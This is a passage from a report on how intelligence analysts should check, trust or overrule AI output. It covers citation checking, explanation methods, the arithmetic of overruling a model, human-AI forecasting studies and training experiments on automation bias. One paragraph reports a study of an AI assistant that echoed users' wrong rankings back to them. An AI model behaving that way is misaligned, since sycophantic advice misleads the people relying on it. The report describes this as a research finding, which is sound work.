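One wrong citation also affects how far the analyst should trust the rest of the summary. Suppose the agency has checked 200 of this model's citations and found 12 wrong, or 6 per cent. If errors occur independently, a summary with 30 citations will contain at least one wrong citation about 84 per cent of the time. Finding one is therefore no reason to abandon the tool, but the analyst shouldn't just correct it and trust the other 29. The analyst should open every citation that supports a key judgement, and a sample of the rest.

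Asking the model for the right citation may only produce another plausible number, which the analyst would also have to check. Running the model again without Report 17 is more informative. If the sentence about blood comes back, it did not depend on that report. However, a language model's wording can vary between runs, so a single changed draft is weak evidence that the sentence did depend on it.

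Citations also don't show what the model left out. The analyst can read a few of the reports that the summary never cites and see whether any of them should have changed it. The summary covers only the 40 reports that somebody selected, and those reports may be wrong, so the analyst still has to judge separately whether an invasion is coming.

### What analysts need to see

An analyst can follow this procedure only if the agency provides the answers. *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, by Knack, Carter and Babuta, addressed this problem in 2022, before language models were common in offices. The Alan Turing Institute published it. According to a summary by UKAuthority, a news site about public-sector technology, the researchers consulted people involved in national security and found that work on explaining machine learning concentrated on the mathematics. They wanted explanations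 suited to the reader, because an analyst, a data scientist and an oversight body need different things. Knack said the difficulty was giving users the right amount of technical information about a model's performance for them to trust it appropriately.

They also recommended that analysts help test prototypes and that agencies offer data science as a support service. Without that service, the analyst in the district example would have had nobody to rerun the model with September's trucks.

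A year earlier, the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), which the British intelligence agencies partly fund, had published a fuller account of what an explanation should contain. In CREST's *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis*, Baber, McCormick and Apperley (2021) describe explanation as the way two parties establish common ground. They have to agree on which features of a situation matter and why. The report distinguishes three levels of relevance, which the flagged district can illustrate:

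| Level | What it contains | In the flagged district |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Features that usually occur together | Many trucks, more radio traffic and attacks |
| Belief | A reason why they occur together | Rebels bring in supplies before they attack |
| Policy | A justification that links the belief to action | Supplies on the move justify sending a drone to look |

A statistical model provides only the first level. CREST's *AI and Senior Managers* warns that people fill in the rest with their own beliefs and hunches, and may see causes in a simple graph that shows none. An analyst who sees "trucks" beside an alert can easily add the story about rebel supplies without noticing that it is his own.

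Baber and colleagues recommend that explanations include the relevant causes and features, suit the audience, let the user take part and, where necessary, help the user act. This is a framework, not an experimental result, but it explains why one standard paragraph for every alert would not be enough. A new analyst might need to learn what the threshold means, while a country specialist might need only the truck count.

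Agencies can show analysts several things that are often described as explanations, and each answers different questions:

| What the analyst sees | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's purpose, training data, test results and known weaknesses | Whether today's case resembles the tests |
| Feature-importance list | Which inputs most affected this output | Whether those inputs are accurate, or cause the event |
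| What-if test | How the output changes when an input changes | What would happen in the world if that input changed |
| Source link | Which document the software attached to a sentence | Whether the document supports the sentence, and what is missing |

A model card is a short document in which developers describe a model and how it performed in tests. Analysts can use a good one to answer most of the first three questions in the procedure. But the people who write the card usually built the model, and they write it before they know where analysts will use the model. Even if the warning model's card was accurate when written, it could be out of date a month after the ceasefire.

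Feature-importance explanations concern a single output. One common method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). The software makes many small changes to the inputs, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The analyst sees the few inputs with the most weight in that formula. CREST's *AI and System Developers* points out that a short list suits people's limited working memory, but that the simple formula may not hold for other cases. If an explanation shows that trucks contributed most to one alert, the analyst shouldn't assume that they contributed most to the next.

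The same guide notes that readers are very good at making up a reason for any combination of features, especially one that fits a story they already had in mind. A feature list can therefore make a wrong alert more convincing, as explanations did for a language model's wrong answers in the large experiment described earlier.

Watching a system work can mislead people too. CREST's guide for managers gives the example of the table-tennis video game Pong. A person follows the ball across the screen, but an AI player may work out where the ball will end up from its angle and speed as it leaves the bat, and ignore its path. A spectator who assumed the AI was following the ball would wrongly expect it to fail if something hid the middle of the screen.

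This suggests a simple check on whether an explanation has helped. The analyst predicts what the model will do if one input changes, and somebody then runs the model with that change. If the analyst said that fewer trucks would cancel the alert and they do, he has understood something about the model. If he is often wrong, the explanation has probably given him confidence without understanding. An agency could also show analysts the feature lists for past alerts and see whether they can tell which alerts were right.

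### Six analysts and CISpaces

CISpaces, a research prototype, is meant to help analysts set out and check their own reasoning. An analyst draws a diagram of claims and evidence, and the program works out which hypotheses survive the objections in the diagram. It can also collect answers from a crowd and record where each piece of information came from. Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues designed CISpaces with professional analysts, and six others from Britain and the United States then evaluated it (*Human-Machine Collaboration in Intelligence Analysis*, 2022).

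The six watched a ten-minute video of the tool, then answered 35 questions on a five-point scale and 17 open questions. Their typical answers were mostly on the favourable side of neutral. They agreed that CISpaces could improve an analysis and that it was relevant to their work, and they liked being able to see a colleague's reasoning. All of them valued the record of where information came from. One explained that a single piece of information often reaches an analyst in several versions and looks like several pieces, as happened with the nurse's remark about blood.

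Time was the main complaint. One analyst expected that drawing the diagrams would make the work take ten times as long, "and time is the one thing that analysts don't have". Another thought that CISpaces might be better for training analysts. Several thought it would be more useful for medium- and long-term analysis, and all six said that users would need a manual and a training module.

The analysts also disagreed about what makes an analysis robust. Two mentioned the amount of information behind it, while others wanted critical review, alternatives or an audit trail. An analyst who judges robustness by quantity may be satisfied with twenty reports that all trace back to one nurse, so an agency should agree on what "robust" means before it buys software.

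Toniolo and colleagues claim in their abstract that the AI methods in CISpaces "advance performance in intelligence analysis". Their evaluation doesn't support this, because nobody compared judgements made with and without the tool, and the six participants had only seen a video of it. The researchers also used the participants' answers to estimate what makes analysts want to adopt the tool. Oddly, those who found it easier to use tended to find it less useful, which the researchers rightly attribute to the tiny sample. The study is better evidence of what analysts want from such a tool than of how it affects their accuracy.

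### When overruling helps

An analyst who has worked through the eight questions may still disagree with the model. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no judgements, 900 of them right, and an analyst overrules 120. Each overruled judgement that was wrong becomes right, and each one that was right becomes wrong:

| Overruled outputs that were wrong | Errors corrected | New errors | Right in the end |
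|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 108 | 804 |
| 50 | 50 | 70 | 880 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 900 |
| 80 | 80 | 40 | 940 |

Overruling raises accuracy only if more than half of the overruled outputs were wrong. The first row shows the average result of overruling outputs at random. The analyst in the second row is much better than that at finding errors, since 42 per cent of the outputs he overruled were wrong, compared with 10 per cent of all outputs. He caught half of the model's mistakes, but accuracy would have been higher if he had left all the outputs unchanged.

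Disagreement alone is a poor reason to overrule an accurate model. Suppose the analyst judges the same 1,000 cases without seeing the model's answers and is right in 700, and that his errors are independent of the model's:

| | Analyst right | Analyst wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 630 | 270 |
| Model wrong | 70 | 30 |

If the model is right in 900 cases and the analyst in 700, they disagree in 340 cases, and the analyst is right in 70 of those, or 21 per cent. If the accuracy figures were reversed, the analyst would be right in 79 per cent of the disagreements. The analyst should therefore usually accept the answer from whichever of the two is more accurate, unless he has a particular reason to doubt this output, such as knowing about the harvest when the model has no data on it. The eight questions help the analyst look for such reasons.

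An agency needs many records to tell which kind of analyst it has. An analyst who is right in half of his overrulings in the long run would still have 50 or fewer successes in 120 about 4 per cent of the time. Ten or twenty overrulings show very little, so it makes sense to combine the records of several analysts working on the same kind of output. When there are more than two possible answers, the agency also has to check the answer the analyst chose instead, because he can reject one wrong explanation and choose another wrong one.

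Accuracy is a misleading measure when some errors do more harm than others. An analyst who dismissed every alert from the warning model would raise its accuracy but give no warning of any attack. If a missed attack does as much harm as 20 false alarms, dismissing an alert is worthwhile only when the chance that it is false exceeds 20 in 21, or about 95 per cent. An ordinary alert before the ceasefire had an 85 per cent chance of being false, so dismissing it was not worthwhile. Dismissing the harvest alert is worthwhile if the analyst is right to put the chance of an attack at 3 per cent, because the chance that it is false is then 97 per cent.

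In CREST's *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves*, Baber's team modelled how people use information and concluded that a person with no other sources should accept an AI system's recommendation only when its confidence exceeds 94 per cent. With two possible answers and equally harmful errors, anything above 50 per cent would be enough. A 94 per cent threshold makes sense if wrongly accepting a recommendation does about sixteen times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. The figure probably reflects the task the team modelled, and an agency shouldn't adopt it for other work. It would also be of little use with a model whose stated confidence is badly calibrated.

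Analysts who work with probabilities usually adjust an output instead of reversing it. In the district example, the analyst moved from the model's 15 per cent to 3 per cent. This adjustment improves the forecast's Brier score on average if attacks follow in fewer than 9 per cent of such cases, the midpoint of the two figures. An agency can check whether they do once it has enough similar adjustments on record.

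### People, models and both together

Experiments show that people who work with an AI system often do worse than the better of the two would do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. One possible reason is that people who are less accurate than a model will spoil more of its answers than they correct unless they choose very carefully which answers to change.

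A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), had a similar result. It uses AI agents to find new studies, extract the results and update the average with little human help. As of October 2026, in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI working together performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone (0.18 to 0.52). The agents may have misread some papers, and the two analyses are not independent if they include many of the same experiments.

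A person and a model together can do worse than the better of the two alone and still do better than the other, so these results don't mean that adding a model makes people worse. An agency also has to test both before it knows which is better, and for questions without precedent it may never find out.

Forecasting is closer to analysts' work than the tasks in most of these experiments. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether people and models could predict events more accurately together than alone. According to USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020), participants chose their own questions, such as whether a G7 country would openly attack Syria before December 2018 and how much crude oil Venezuela would produce in October 2019.

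*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* reports on one of the competing systems, SAGE, in which 1,085 people made forecasts on 398 questions over eight months. The system as a whole was more accurate than a comparison group that had no machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw machine forecasts also did better than those who saw only historical data. IARPA puts the programme's gain over forecasts by people alone at 10 per cent.

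Some of SAGE's gain may have come from its formula for combining human and machine forecasts, which gave more weight to people with better records and corrected for overconfidence. An analyst who looks at a model's forecast and then decides alone doesn't have this help. Also, the main comparison was with people working without a model, so the result is compatible with Vaccaro's.

IARPA's research ended in May 2020, before language models could produce useful forecasts. More recent comparisons of people and language models have produced conflicting results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that its developers tested on ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions about future events. They found no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and that of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains that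 human participants in ForecastBench had seven days to answer, while the teams running language models received the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, to limit the time they had to influence the forecasts manually.

Other tests have favoured people. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cites a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus in which experts beat language-model systems by a significant margin. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people and GPT-4o received the same evidence about possible scientific advances. People answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 52.5 per cent correctly, barely better than chance. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about the models analysts are likely to use now. An agency can't settle the matter from published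 comparisons and would have to test its own model against its own analysts on the kind of questions they handle.

Even when neither is clearly better, combining the two can be worthwhile if they make different mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* also collected 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. The system's forecasts combined with the market's were more accurate than the market's alone. As with SAGE, a formula combined the forecasts, so nobody had to decide case by case which forecast to believe.

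*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied people making that decision themselves. Its 78 participants, students from Berkeley and other adults, worked in teams of three on market questions about economics, business and international relations. Twelve teams worked without a language model, and the other 14 each had one of four models. Some participants copied the model's answer, some used the model to check a guess they had already made, and others reasoned back and forth with it.

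The study concluded that people's own abilities predicted success better than the model's benchmark scores did. With only three or four teams per model, it could easily have missed a real difference between the models. It also can't show which way of working is best, because participants chose their own, and the more able ones tended to choose differently from the rest. To find out whether analysts should write down their own estimate before they see the model's, an agency would have to randomly assign some of them to do so.

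## What training experiments have shown

The surest way to find out whether a course works is to randomly assign analysts to take it or not, then give both groups the same test. The test needs to measure how many correct drafts analysts accept as well as how many wrong ones, because a course can make them accept fewer wrong drafts just by making them more reluctant to accept any draft.

### Better discrimination or more suspicion

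Suppose a language model drafts 100 judgements, 80 right and 20 wrong. Before any training, an analyst called Clara accepts 72 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. One course tells her only that models make mistakes, and she responds by rejecting a quarter of the drafts she would have accepted, right and wrong alike. Another course teaches her to open the cited reports, and she now catches most of the errors:

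| | Right drafts accepted | Wrong drafts accepted | Gap between the two rates | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 30 points | 80 |
| After the warning | 54 of 80 (68%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 23 points | 65 |
| After learning to check | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 70 points | 88 |

Both courses reduce the number of wrong drafts she accepts, so a researcher who counted only those would call both a success. The courses differ in the gap between her acceptance rates for right and wrong drafts. This gap measures discrimination, the ability to tell right output from wrong, and is zero for someone who accepts drafts at random. A useful trial therefore has to include both right and wrong output and report what people did with each.

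### Teaching probability

Mandel's experiment with 43 Canadian trainee analysts is one of the few to test a lesson on people in the profession. After the trainees tried eight problems, Mandel gave them a brief tutorial of 22 slides, with three worked examples, that taught them to replace percentages with counts. In the version for intelligence work, the trainee imagines a population, splits it into insurgents and others, and then splits each group by test result. The chance that someone who tests positive is an insurgent is the number of insurgents who test positive divided by the total number of people who test positive. The earlier table of 10,000 district-weeks applies the same method to the warning model.

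The trainees then did better on eight more problems of matched difficulty, and the weakest improved most. Their probabilities for the two rival groups added up to 99 per cent on average, up from 91. Excluding three trainees who had mostly answered "fifty-fifty", the share whose answers added up to 100 per cent on every problem rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The share who always chose the group they had rated as likelier rose from 53 to 83 per cent.

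Some of this improvement may have come from simple subtraction, because the tutorial told trainees that the two answers must add up to 100 per cent. But subtraction alone would often have made their estimates less accurate. For example, a trainee who answered 42 per cent for Group A, when the correct answer was 95, would get 58 for Group B, when the correct answer was 5. Mandel found that the estimates moved closer to the correct ones, especially where they had been furthest off, so the trainees had probably learned more than to subtract.

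The experiment had no untaught group, so practice on the first eight problems may explain part of the gain. The two groups in the problems were always the same size, so the trainees never had to use an unequal base rate, as they would have to with a warning model's alerts. They also never had to accept or reject a model's output. An analyst who can calculate that 15 per cent of alerts are right is less likely to be misled by one, but still needs other evidence to tell a true alert from a false one.

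Mandel tested his trainees immediately after training, but he cites three experiments by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer that followed people for longer. The two researchers spent one or two hours teaching some people with diagrams of counts and others with Bayes' rule as a formula. Both groups did much better right after training. At the last test, five weeks later in two experiments and three months later in the third, the diagram groups still did as well, while the formula groups had lost much of their gain.

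### Teaching people to forecast

Forecasting tournaments have tested training over a longer period and on questions closer to those analysts face. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, competed in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which participants gave probabilities for political and economic events. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues report that training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over the control group in each of four years. *Better forecasting* describes two kinds of training, one in probabilistic reasoning and one in building scenarios by questioning assumptions, identifying what drives events and considering the best and worst cases.

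A gain of that size is modest for any one forecast. If the untrained group had a Brier score of 0.20, that would be equivalent to giving a probability of about 55 per cent to every event that happened and 45 per cent to every event that did not. A 10 per cent improvement, to 0.18, would move those figures to about 58 and 42. The gain would still be worthwhile for an agency that makes thousands of forecasts a year, particularly since it takes only an hour of teaching.

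Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that the project's training in probability improved both calibration and resolution, which is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. The earlier model that gave 1 per cent for every district-week had perfect calibration but no resolution. The gain in resolution suggests that the better scores did not come from caution alone. An overconfident forecaster can score better by moving every probability towards the middle, but this does not sort the events any better, so it cannot raise resolution.

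The forecasting experiment is the strongest evidence in favour of training, because it combines a comparison group, real events and several years of results. The evidence is still indirect, since the forecasters were predicting events and the experiment did not measure how they would have treated a model's draft. They also worked on questions with definite answers, and eventually learned what those answers were.

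### Structured techniques and statistical correction

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is the structured technique analysts are most likely to meet in a course. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks which evidence conflicts with which hypotheses, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. ACH appears in the US government's *Tradecraft Primer* and the British defence ministry's *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*. Dhami and colleagues (2019) call its popularity surprising because researchers had hardly tested it.

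They also point out that the method can depart from Bayes' rule when one hypothesis is much more likely than the others from the start. Suppose all the evidence in the flagged district fits both a grain harvest and a rebel supply run. The table then gives no reason to prefer either, even if trucks in October have meant grain in 19 of the last 20 cases.

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave a test problem to two groups of analysts from the same cohort. One group had recently learned the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and used it on the problem. The other had not learned it and could work as they liked. The trained group was better at judging how useful each piece of information was, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate than the untrained group's.

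The researchers got much better results by correcting the analysts' numbers afterwards, which required no training. For example, if an analyst gives 70 per cent to one hypothesis and 50 per cent to its only rival, the smallest change that makes them add up to 100 is to 60 and 40. Adjusting every analyst's answers in this way and then averaging them across analysts cut the average error by 61 per cent. But the correction works only if several analysts give numerical probabilities for the same full set of hypotheses, which is seldom possible when one person has an hour to review a draft.

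The layout of the table may be part of the problem with ACH. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports an experiment with 161 people in which the usual layout did not reduce confirmation bias, the habit of looking mainly for support for a favoured hypothesis. It also did not make people more sensitive to the credibility of the evidence. Putting the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns did reduce the bias. The experiment tested the table rather than a training course, and its participants were not the analysts in the paper's second study. Still, it suggests that agencies should test even small details of a technique before they teach it to everyone.

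### Warning people about errors

The simplest way to train people to use AI is to tell them to be careful. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such an instruction on 131 people, some of them students in a laboratory and others online. Participants sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, or decided whether pictures were real photographs. They first worked alone, then did the task again one to nine days later with advice they believed came from an AI. The researchers told half of them to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, and gave the others neutral instructions. For part of the second session, the advice got much worse.

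The sceptical instruction lowered performance and made no lasting difference to how much trust people reported. After the advice got worse, both groups reported more trust and less distrust. On this evidence, people can encounter a run of errors without becoming warier, so training that exposes analysts to a system's failures, as is often suggested, may also need instructors to point the errors out. Timing may matter too, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes how they use it later.

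Other warnings have done better. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of participants warned about possible errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 82 per cent of the others. The researchers conclude that a warning makes people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. However, both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, and people who notice that some answers are wrong may not know which ones.

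Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both kinds of mistake. They recruited 400 American crowdworkers, people who do short online tasks for pay, and gave each of them two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The table covers only cases in which the advice differed from the first answer:

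| What came with the advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| A reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting on words the model was unsure of | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| The reasoning, but not the final answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The reminder seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, while highlighting mostly made them reject more of both. Only the reminder's improvement in the ratio of good to bad acceptance was statistically significant, and it was one of twelve such comparisons, so it could easily be luck. When the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar, none of the three changes significantly improved that ratio. Bo and colleagues warn that users may stop noticing a reminder that appears on every answer. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after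 they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after a correct decision.

Every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so the experiment cannot show how much that step helps. Committing first was not enough by itself, because participants with no other safeguard still switched to wrong advice more than half the time.

Writing down an estimate first can also backfire if the model sees it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, then discussed the problem with an AI assistant that tended to repeat their mistakes back to them. Some then had general training in writing prompts, while others learned how to prevent this behavior. The specific training made the assistant copy wrong rankings less often, but people's errors still spread into its advice. The training helped by improving the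 output before anyone had to judge it. An analyst who writes down an estimate first would do well to keep it out of the prompt.

### Teaching people how language models work

AI literacy courses attempt more than a warning, since they explain why a model makes mistakes. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One was a short introduction to ChatGPT. The other added how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, and took about four minutes to read. The pupils then solved eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong:

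| Text | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25 points |
| Full text | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14 points |

This result looks like that of Clara's first course. The small fall in acceptance of wrong advice could be due to chance, but the larger fall in acceptance of right advice was statistically significant. Pupils who read the full text felt they knew more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but were, if anything, worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones. With 36 pupils, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers also left out five people who skimmed the full text in under 30 seconds, so the two groups may no longer have been quite alike.

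Across both groups, pupils rejected wrong recommendations 69 times but went on to solve the puzzle correctly in only 22 of those cases. A trial that counts every rejection as a success will therefore overstate how much final judgements improve.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with better results. In Chiang and Yin's experiment, people who read a short warning that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data relied on it less when it was wrong. In Morrill and Noetel's, a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. Chiang and Yin's readers learned when to doubt the system, which is more useful than learning only that it sometimes fails. That may explain the difference in results, but the studies also used different tasks, and the general reminder in Bo's experiment did well without being so specific.

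A longer course that included practice had a more encouraging result. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended did six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

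Pupils from the workshop accepted 52 per cent of the poor prompts, against 67 per cent in the other group. They accepted good prompts almost as often as the other group did, at 74 per cent against 79. When they accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent in the other group. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also corresponded more closely to the quality of the prompt. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

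The pattern looks much more like better discrimination between good and poor prompts than general suspicion. However, the difference between the groups on a standard measure of this discrimination was not statistically significant. The researchers think the workshop may have done more to make pupils act on their doubts than to make those doubts more accurate. Attendance depended on the school timetable, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start.

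People's self-ratings after a course are a poor substitute for these tests. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 274 participants either acted out the training of a language model or did a control activity. Those who acted out the training rated their AI literacy at 55.2 points, against 51.4 for the control group. Trust in AI fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both activities covered AI's limits. It seems easy to make people trust AI less, and a fall in trust does not show which answers they would now reject.

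Professionals have taken much longer courses, but the trials involving them had no untrained group for comparison. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all taken the same course, and about 70 per cent of them chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial therefore shows that they were still vulnerable to flawed advice after the course, but not what the course added. Both groups in the later trial with traffic lights had also been trained. The lights gave physicians a reason to doubt some recommendations more than others, which no course can provide in advance.

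Training improved 32 intelligence analysts' ability to recognise AI-generated images, but an analyst reviewing a model's draft already knows that a model wrote it and has to decide whether it is true.

### From the classroom to the analyst's desk

One reason to be careful in applying these results is that experimenters often make half of the advice wrong, and an agency would be unlikely to keep a tool that failed so often. Suspicion does more harm when the tool is more accurate. If the Estonian pupils' acceptance rates stayed the same, the full text would have lowered their share of correct decisions from 62 to 57 per cent with advice that was right half the time, and from 77 to 62 per cent with advice that was right 90 per cent of the time. People would probably adjust somewhat to a better tool, but a warning could still do considerably more harm at work than it did in the classroom.

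Analysts may also be less gullible than the volunteers before any training. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares thirteen experiments, nine of which found automation bias. Five of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real work, though the trials with physicians are a reason not to rely too heavily on this finding. If analysts do accept fewer wrong answers to begin with, a course has less over-reliance to correct and a greater risk of harming judgement that is already good.

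Most of the tests also had a definite answer that participants could reach within minutes. Counting cases should transfer fairly well to an alert whose catch rate and false-alarm rate the analyst knows, because the calculation is the same. It will help much less with a summary of two hundred reports, where the hard part is noticing what is missing. The forecasting results are a better guide to judgements about a coup or an invasion, and they suggest that a short course can produce a small but real improvement. None of these experiments measured how much of that improvement would last in an office where the evidence is ambiguous and nobody scores the judgements.

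Delayed feedback is likely to make excessive suspicion harder to correct than excessive trust. A reader may eventually complain about a wrong draft that an analyst passed on, but a correct draft that the analyst rejected usually disappears. Unless the agency keeps rejected drafts and checks them later, nobody will find out if the course has made the analyst too suspicious.

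## What analysts, supervisors and commanders should be taught

Some short courses have improved people's judgement and others seem to have made it worse, so agencies have to choose carefully what to teach. They disagree most about how much analysts need to know about AI. One view is that analysts only need to understand AI output well enough to question it, and another is that they should learn to build AI tools themselves. Some intelligence officers would instead pair analysts with data scientists and let each do what they are trained for.

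### Analysts as consumers

Ellison argues in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* that analysts should be able to commission AI tools and judge their output, but don't have to develop or operate them. He wants courses to teach analysts to answer three sets of questions:

1. **Purpose.** What kinds of question can the tool address, and is the decision-maker's question one of them?
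2. **Data.** How large, sound and relevant was the dataset on which developers trained the tool? Does it resemble the data available for the present case?
3. **Meaning.** Is the output a description, a predictive estimate, a classification or evidence of a cause? What limits its accuracy, and when can the analyst trust it?

The uses of a model's output depend on whether it describes, predicts or gives evidence about causes. A description may help to locate a target, and a prediction may help a unit to prepare. A government that wants to weaken the cause of an event needs evidence about what causes it.

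Ellison doesn't think analysts can leave these questions to specialists. Some specialists have money or a reputation at stake and may make a tool seem more mysterious than it is. Many also had narrow technical training, which may not have taught them to ask whether a tool suits the question or whether chance, a flawed method or deception could explain its result. He also doesn't expect younger recruits to solve the problem, because people who grew up with digital technology may trust it more and criticise it less.

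One difficulty with this argument is that an analyst who asks whether the training data resemble today's case usually has to get the answer from the people who built or run the model. If they say "yes, broadly", an analyst who has never handled a dataset may not know what to ask next. Ellison's consumers therefore still depend on the specialists he warns them about, though less blindly.

### Analysts as builders

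Learning to build tools would reduce that dependence. Soldiers learn to take a rifle apart and deal with a malfunction, and instructors at the US Army Command and General Staff College want officers to understand a language model in the same way. According to DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* (2026), the instructors also argue that service members know what their tools need to do and can now make them without waiting for a programmer.

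DefenseScoop's *Too much data, too few analysts* applies the argument to intelligence. It describes analysts with no software development background who have built bots that do a week's work in a few hours. Fazal Mohammed of Amazon Web Services says that analysts who can build prototypes and test them on past events stop being passive consumers and become "active architects". The contractor General Dynamics Information Technology paid for the article, and both it and Amazon have an interest in agencies building more with AI. The argument could still be right, but the article doesn't report how often the bots made mistakes.

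It also suggests an exercise that shows why building a tool and testing it are different skills. An analyst would feed a model historical data, for example on the Cuban Missile Crisis, and compare its output with what happened. This can work for a model trained only on earlier events, but a language model could pass by reproducing the outcome from its training data. An analyst can learn to build a bot in a few days without learning to spot this flaw in the test.

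Deeper expertise takes much longer. Mario Roberts, the chief AI officer for US Army Intelligence, says the Army's workforce doesn't yet have the skills to train, adjust and deploy models, and that retraining people does not build expertise (ExecutiveGov's *Army Intelligence’s CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps* (2026)). He admits the Army recently deployed a model in a way it later realised was wrong for that model. If the Army doesn't have enough experts to run its own systems, it is unlikely to make every analyst an expert.

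### Pairing analysts with data scientists

SABLE SPEAR, a US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) project, shows how pairing can work. It set out to map the networks that sell illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and won an agency award in December 2019. *Lessons from SABLE SPEAR* (Dudley, 2021) is an insider's account in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. Dudley was a division chief at the DIA and approved of the project.

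Brian Drake, who led a team of all-source analysts, proposed hiring a small Silicon Valley company that had already built models of political stability. His team expected to struggle with the language of AI, so it borrowed two data scientists from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, to interpret. Together they travelled to Palo Alto and explained the fentanyl trade to the company. The analysts described some typical patterns and named datasets that might be useful. The company had to research the rest itself from open sources.

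The DIA also told the company to show its work, to the standard analysts follow when citing evidence in a finished report, so that Drake's team could check it. After four months, the company had identified twice as many companies in the trade, five times as many people and ten times as many illicit activities as the analysts had. The analysts examined the evidence and rejected some of the names as false positives. The company then corrected the part of its software that had produced them.

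Dudley calls the findings "profound" but doesn't report how many names were false. Suppose the analysts had listed 100 people and the company 500. The increase would be 400 per cent whether 10 or 200 of the 500 were innocent. The analysts also didn't repeat their own search with the same time and data, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the software and how much from searching again. It's also unclear what the two borrowed data scientists contributed.

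The project then gave each person or company a "criminality index". Someone who posted 30 advertisements for drugs scored higher than someone who posted four, and selling several kinds of illegal goods raised the score further. Dudley writes that the scores helped prioritise targets for validation and arrest. Such a score measures visible offences, so a careful wholesaler who never advertises could score low. An analyst who knows the trade is more likely to notice this than a programmer, which is a good reason to pair them.

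In *The Prevailing Narratives About Open-Source Intelligence Are Misguided*, Dudley and Clopper (2023) later drew on the experience to propose leaving much of the work of establishing "what is happening" to algorithms. Analysts would then have more time for "so what", meaning what the events imply and what a government could do about them. They would tell data scientists what to look for and validate the results, and agencies would make this a central part of analysts' performance assessments.

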